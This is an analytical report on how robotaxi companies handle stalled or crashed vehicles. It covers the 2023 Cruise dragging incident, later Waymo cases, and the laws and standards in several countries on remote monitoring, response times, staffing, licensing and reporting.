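The remote staff almost certainly could not have prevented the dragging, which began 1.83 seconds after the impact. Even if an operator had connected after five seconds, recognised the danger at once and pressed a stop button one second later, half a second of network delay would have meant that the command arrived 6.5 seconds after the impact, when the car was already slowing down. In practice people need much longer. Koopman suggests that a driver taking over in a chaotic scene needs 45 seconds or a minute, and that a remote driver needs more. Only the car could have prevented the second movement, by waiting for permission.

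What the remote staff knew is less clear. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not question either operator because one declined and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) concluded that the investigation had not established exactly what the team saw. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging that night. However, Koopman points out that the remote staff were contractors, so this finding does not cover them.

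About three minutes after the crash, the car sent the remote centre a 14-second video that showed the collision but ended before the dragging, so anyone relying on it would have thought the car had stayed where it stopped. The remote staff described the crash as a "minor collision", and Cruise took two hours to raise it to the highest severity level.

The remote staff could have called for help, but a bystander made the emergency call about two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency dispatchers. When responders arrived, about eight minutes after the crash, they asked the remote staff through the car's link to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian.

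The next day, a Cruise manager told an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission that the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance, but did not mention that it had then moved again. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise's staff maintained that they had tried to show regulators the full video but that poor internet connections had interrupted it.

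### The Santa Monica collision of January 2026

After a later collision, a Waymo car stayed still until a person had dealt with it. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the road between two vehicles. The Waymo car, which was empty and travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. It stopped in its lane almost immediately. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

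According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The agent was right to call for help before clearing the lane, which was outside a school at drop-off time.

It was also a much easier case than the one in San Francisco. It happened in daylight, and the girl had walked away from the car, so she could not be under it. In its preliminary account, the NTSB does not say how long the agent waited or what the agent checked before moving the car.

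### Redwood City and other cars that police had to move

In August 2025, a fire near Redwood City, south of San Francisco, held up traffic on Interstate 280. A Waymo car with a passenger tried to use the hard shoulder to pass the stopped vehicles and got stuck, according to Blasting News' *Waymo, robotaxi in panne* (2026). The original investigation, TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, reports that remote assistance could not get the car moving. A Waymo employee then called 911 and asked for officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger. About 30 minutes after the call, a California Highway Patrol officer drove the car to a car park, where a Waymo worker took it over, according to a second Blasting News article (2026).

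Leaving the car in place would have been the worse choice, because emergency vehicles often use the hard shoulder when the lanes are full, and there was a fire nearby. The 2 mph tool that Waymo later described to Senator Markey seems designed for similar situations, but it may not have existed at the time.

TechCrunch found at least six cases in which police or firefighters had taken control of Waymo cars and moved them out of traffic. In one, a police officer moved the car that was blocking an ambulance at the mass shooting in Austin. A spokesperson for the ambulance service said the officer had followed established protocol (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). Drivers also call the police. Wilson writes that the woman who reported spending 50 minutes behind stationary Waymo cars at a traffic light eventually did so.

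### Who should do the work

Responders can move a Waymo car by disengaging its driving system and taking the wheel, but they cannot do this with a Zoox vehicle because it has no steering wheel. Manual access is useful because an officer already on the scene can clear a lane long before a company crew arrives. There is disagreement about how often cities should have to use it.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the city hearing on 2 March 2026 that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, and called this untenable. According to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, she said police had to help clear Waymo cars from at least four intersections during the December blackout. Waymo knew of only two cars that responders moved by hand. Both figures may be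 right, because Carroll also counted places where officers called the company or a tow truck.

Waymo's representative at the hearing said the company had helped train 1,000 of the city's responders. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood replied that Waymo apparently still expected them to do roadside assistance and was only offering to train them better. In a later statement, Waymo said it had added manual access at first responders' request, did not want it to be the default, and aimed for its cars to leave the lane by themselves wherever possible.

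Mahmood's objection is sound, because training makes each removal quicker but does not reduce the number of removals. Waymo could answer it with figures, but it declined to tell TechCrunch how often its own roadside team goes out. It has also not disclosed how large that team is or how it would cover the roughly 20 more cities Waymo plans to serve.

The public pays for an officer's time. Bryant Walker Smith, in a commentary for Stanford CIS, writes that responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. A city could charge the company for each removal, as many American cities do for repeated false burglar alarms, but it should exempt calls about injuries so that operators don't hesitate to make them.

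### Field crews, tow trucks and retrieval times

Waymo has its own roadside team and a network of local towing companies. During the blackout, the team moved dozens of cars. Waymo first told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to depots in waves, which kept them from adding to the congestion.

Many jobs are much smaller, such as closing a door. A Waymo car cannot drive with a door open, so if a passenger leaves one ajar, the car plays a loudspeaker message asking passers-by to close it. Waymo also uses an app called Honk to pay tow-truck drivers more than $20 to close a door, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which draws on Washington Post reporting.

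Waymo offers $60 to $80 on the app for a tow. Its cars have all-wheel drive, so they need a flatbed truck, which normally costs a lot more. Tow drivers can turn the job down, and are most likely to when they have better-paid work, as in a citywide emergency. One operator said his crews could spend between ten minutes and an hour looking for a car because Waymo does not share the car's exact location. Sending the coordinates would probably shorten retrievals more cheaply than hiring more crews.

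Public evidence on retrieval times comes mainly from individual cases. Cruise's field staff reached the 2023 crash in 10 to 15 minutes, while the police took about 30 minutes to move the car in Redwood City. In Wuhan, one rider waited an hour and a half for a specialist who never came. These cases made the news because something had gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to the typical wait.

After the blackout, the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how long its cars had been stopped before it took corrective action. Waymo answered with the number of stoppages and how they ended, but not how long they lasted. By Waymo's figures, crews retrieved at most 63 cars, including some parked out of the way of traffic, which is few enough that Waymo could publish the time from stop to removal for each one.

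## What laws and standards require

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found in its 2026 inquiry. Some American states and several other countries regulate it, but their rules differ on whether anyone has to watch the vehicles, how fast staff must respond, how many vehicles one person may cover, what licence staff need, where they must work, and what a company must report.

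### The main texts

| Place | Text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulations | Adopted 28 April 2026; emergency-response duties in force since 1 July |
| Germany | Road Traffic Act, sections on autonomous driving | In force since July 2021 |
| Germany | Remote-driving ordinance | In force since 1 December 2025, as a five-year trial |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed in May 2024; government planned full operation for the second half of 2027 |
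| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since September 2022 |
| France | Ordinance 2021-443 and Decree 2021-873 | In force |
| United Nations | Regulation on automated driving systems | Adoption planned for June 2026, entry into force for early 2027 |
| China | Transport ministry's trial guidelines | Issued in December 2023 |
| China | Mandatory ADS safety standard | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
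| Japan | Road Traffic Act, as amended | In force since April 2023 |

The California dates come from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The UN regulation covers vehicle approval and monitoring and leaves control room staffing to national law.

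On 22 May 2026, the US House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). The article's headline is wrong, since the vote was in committee and not in the full House. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for driverless trucks. The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal standards for automated vehicles more generally. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reported in February 2026 that the bill had advanced in the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11.

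### Who has to be watching

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to have a system and process to "continuously monitor the status and functionality" of each vehicle and of its link to remote staff. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the same for commercial fleets. Neither article requires a person to do the monitoring, so a program that checks heartbeat signals and fault reports would probably be enough. A car that had stopped because it mistook a road marking for a queue of traffic would pass both checks. Companies must also describe what data they monitor and what their staff do when a car reaches a minimal risk condition, so the DMV could ask whether they monitor each car's progress.

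German law requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the ADS and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, and most of the duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. When the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the occupants *unverzüglich* (without undue delay) and take the steps needed to protect traffic. In Koopman's terms, the supervisor is mainly a decider and a responder. If the software keeps choosing "wait" without signalling a problem, it is hard to see which of these duties would apply.

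Britain's Act is broader because it makes a licensed operator generally responsible for both detecting and responding to problems during a driverless journey. It comes closest to covering a stall that the vehicle does not report, since the operator's duty does not depend on a report. How much the duty requires in practice will depend on the detailed rules for operators.

Japan requires a supervisor either in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring post. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the automated operation immediately if it is not. This rule covers a frozen screen, which the other laws cover only through general duties.

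In the EU, a manufacturer can choose whether to rely on a remote operator. If it does, the vehicle must have cameras covering its interior and surroundings, an audiovisual link that occupants can use to call the operator, and doors that the operator can open remotely. Approval tests should include scenarios in which the operator is absent. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) summarises these requirements. Under the EU regulation, the remote operator "shall not drive the fully automated vehicle". However, a worker standing within 10 metres and in direct sight of the vehicle may drive it by remote control after a minimal risk manoeuvre, which would help a field crew clear a lane.

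The EU regulation also bars an ADS from resuming normal operation after a crash until its self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe state. Because a self-check alone is enough, the rule might not have kept the Cruise robotaxi from moving again after its 2023 collision. Its software had misclassified the collision and could have passed a check based on the same mistake.

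### How fast someone has to respond

California's response deadlines apply to contact from emergency officials. During the San Francisco blackout, a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. For vehicles under 10,001 pounds, staff must answer calls to a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. The person who answers needs "situational awareness of the autonomous vehicle", so a call-centre agent with no view of the car would not qualify. An officer beside the car must also be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through its voice link. Heavy trucks need an emergency line with the same deadline.

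Officials can also send a message that closes an area to robotaxis. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, compared with the roughly half an hour that Austin waited after the mass shooting in March. The limit doesn't cover how long the cars take to leave. The California DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate the closure. Cars already inside must leave, but a stalled car cannot do so until someone moves it.

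The rules set no such deadline for requests from a car or its passengers. A company short of staff in a blackout could therefore meet its legal deadlines by moving agents from the cars' queue to the emergency line, which would leave the cars stopped for longer. The DMV can look for this risk in advance because each company's safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe enough, must describe its triggers for remote assistance and its response times.

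Every remote assistant in California must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. This ability would help rescuers who need a car to stay still, but a remote command is too slow to prevent most collisions.

German and Japanese laws use words such as "without delay" and "immediately" instead of setting a limit in seconds. This avoids an arbitrary number, but a company may learn only after an accident whether it responded fast enough. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill for national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

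### No deadline for detecting a stall

None of these laws appears to set a maximum time for detecting a stall, and the main technical standards do not set one either. SAE J3016 defines terms and imposes no duties on operators. The AVSC's 2023 document is a voluntary best practice for remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) criticised that document in letters to the companies for not identifying the safety risks that remote assistance could introduce.

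The British Standards Institution (BSI) has published two guides with recommendations for remote operation, one on its technical systems (BSI Flex 1886) and one on human factors (BSI Flex 1887). ISO 22737, an international standard from 2021, sets performance requirements for low-speed automated vehicles on fixed routes and is mainly about the vehicle.

Definitions of a remote driver differ. Under J3016, a remote driver may sit inside the vehicle if they are not in the driver's seat and do not use the built-in controls. BSI Flex 1887 places the remote driver outside the vehicle, as Shi and colleagues point out. California also defines a remote driver as someone who is not in the driver's seat, so a technician steering from the back seat with a handheld controller would seem to need a remote driver permit there.

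A deadline for detecting stalled vehicles would not need new technology. The California Public Utilities Commission already counts stoppages once they last two minutes. A rule could require a person to open the car's video within a set time after that, with a shorter limit for cars on railway tracks or in freeway lanes. The company would still need a good way to monitor whether its cars are making progress, because it can time only the stoppages it detects.

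### How many vehicles per person

China's 2023 guidelines let driverless taxis use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government consents and there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need at least 1,000 officers on duty, compared with Waymo's 70. The website Human Progress reports that regulators have since relaxed the rule.

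California sets no ratio of remote agents to vehicles, but a company must explain how it determines "how many agents are required to be available to respond to requests". German and Japanese law set no maximum either. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a revised bill of 9 November 2026 in Washington, DC, would let the city's taxi regulator set ratios and limit remote operators' hours. The bill would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles.

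Inspectors can check the ratio of remote agents to vehicles by counting both, but the ratio is a poor measure of service because waits also depend on whether the agents share one queue. A limit on waiting times would address the harm directly and let a company with better software employ fewer agents. The limit should apply to the worst hour as well as the average, because long waits on a single evening, such as during the San Francisco blackout, would barely change an annual average.

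### Licences and overseas staff

In California, a remote assistant must hold "a valid driver's license" and be trained and certified for each type of request. The rule does not require an American licence. Companies must record where each licence was issued, which suggests the DMV expects some to be foreign.

California sets stricter conditions for remote drivers than for remote assistants. Remote drivers need a state permit and three years with a valid licence, no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years. Their employer must explain how it will reduce fatigue, and those who drive heavy trucks must follow truckers' limits on working hours and take part in drug and alcohol testing. The section on remote assistants has no matching rules on fatigue or testing, although a tired or drunk assistant could also make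 mistakes, such as misreading a school bus.

Requirements for remote supervisors vary widely. France requires them to hold a licence for the category of vehicle they supervise. Germany's 2022 ordinance added a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. Japan does not require a driving licence. Florida requires remote operators to hold a licence and to be in the United States, and was the only state with such a location rule, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

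The dispute in the United States over overseas remote assistants is mainly about Waymo. Half of its remote assistants work overseas, including in the Philippines, and hold local driving licences instead of American ones. None of the other six companies in the senator's inquiry uses overseas staff. The senator's office argues that a foreign driving test does not cover American road rules, that distance adds delay, and that foreign law may protect passengers' data less well. It also warns that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles".

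Waymo disputes that an agent's distance from the car is the important factor. The extra delay is about a tenth of a second, which rarely matters to a stopped car. In the best-known error, an agent in Michigan misjudged a school bus in Austin, which suggests that location was not the cause. But one case cannot show whether overseas agents make more or fewer mistakes. Waymo scores its agents for correctness, so it could answer much of this question by publishing the scores for each centre.

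A licence also tests imperfectly what an assistant needs to know. Traffic rules differ between American states, so someone with a Michigan licence may not know Texas law. Much of a driving test covers physical control of a car, which an assistant never exercises. Motional employs a few assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, and whom a strict licence rule would exclude for a reason unrelated to their work. A written test on the rules of every place an assistant serves would address the concern about competence more directly.

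The security argument against foreign centres is harder to dismiss. Encryption and limits on what an assistant can command reduce the danger from a hijacked workstation in any country, but American authorities have less power to inspect a foreign centre or compel its staff to testify. After the Cruise crash, the company's own investigators could not question two remote operators, even though both were in Arizona.

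The BUILD America 250 Act would require autonomous trucks' remote drivers and assistants "who actually perform the driving task" to hold commercial licences and work in the United States or its territories, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. If the final law used similar words, companies could argue that their assistants only advise and so are exempt. In August, Guthrie (2026) reported in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* that the driverless-truck company had chosen US-based staff.

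### What companies must report

California's new rules require monthly reports on immobilised vehicles from companies with a driverless testing permit. This duty starts 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if the count began on the day of adoption. Each report must include:

- the time and exact location of the stop;
- how many minutes the vehicle stood before a person at the scene or a remote driver drove it;
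- what the company tried first, and how the vehicle was finally moved;
- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or station, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on railway tracks;
- whether several of the company's vehicles were immobilised within 50 metres of each other.

These facts were missing after the San Francisco blackout, and the last item would show chains of robotaxis blocking each other. However, the list includes the time until someone drove the vehicle but not the time until staff first noticed the stall. If a car stood for 40 minutes, the data would not show whether it spent most of that time unnoticed or waiting for a tow truck, and the two problems need different remedies.

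Commercial services need a separate deployment permit. A company applying for one to run driverless vehicles must give the DMV a summary of its immobilisations over the previous 12 months. It must also report its average and maximum latency, which Tesla and Aurora withheld from the senator. The public might not see these figures, because companies can ask the DMV to keep such information confidential.

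Federal reporting under NHTSA's standing order covers crashes, and the truck bill would write similar duties into law. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* reports that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would replace the order with a national database of crashes and mileage. The draft would also override some state rules, so whether California could still require stall reports could depend on how broadly courts read that provision.

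In the EU, the vehicle's event recorder must store the vehicle's requests to a remote operator and the operator's inputs. German law also requires records of approved manoeuvres and interventions, and the authorities can request these records. Both rules show that counting interventions is practical, but neither requires the records to be published.

### Should intervention rates be public?

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wants companies to disclose how often their vehicles request remote help. It considers Tesla's failure to do so especially worrying because Tesla's staff can drive cars remotely and because a product Tesla sells as "Full Self-Driving" needs constant supervision. The companies object that they define requests differently from one another and that the figures are commercially sensitive.

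An older discrepancy illustrates the problem of definitions. In 2021, a former Waymo remote operator reportedly said that he had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for all of 2020. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey called the explanation for the discrepancy unclear. The operator and the company may have counted different events, but readers could not have learned from the official figure how often people helped.

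In the letters, the senator suggested a better measure, asking for both the number of sessions per mile or trip and the share in which human input changed the car's driving plan. That share would separate precautionary questions from help that the car used. To separate harmful answers, like the one in Austin, from useful ones, companies would also need to report how many answers proved wrong.

Koopman's warning about pressure to reduce requests for help is the strongest reason against a public ranking by intervention rate. Publishing how long cars stall and the longest waits for an answer alongside the rate would weaken that pressure, because cars that asked too late would block the road for longer. Regulators could audit the definitions and keep street-level details confidential where they would reveal a passenger's movements.
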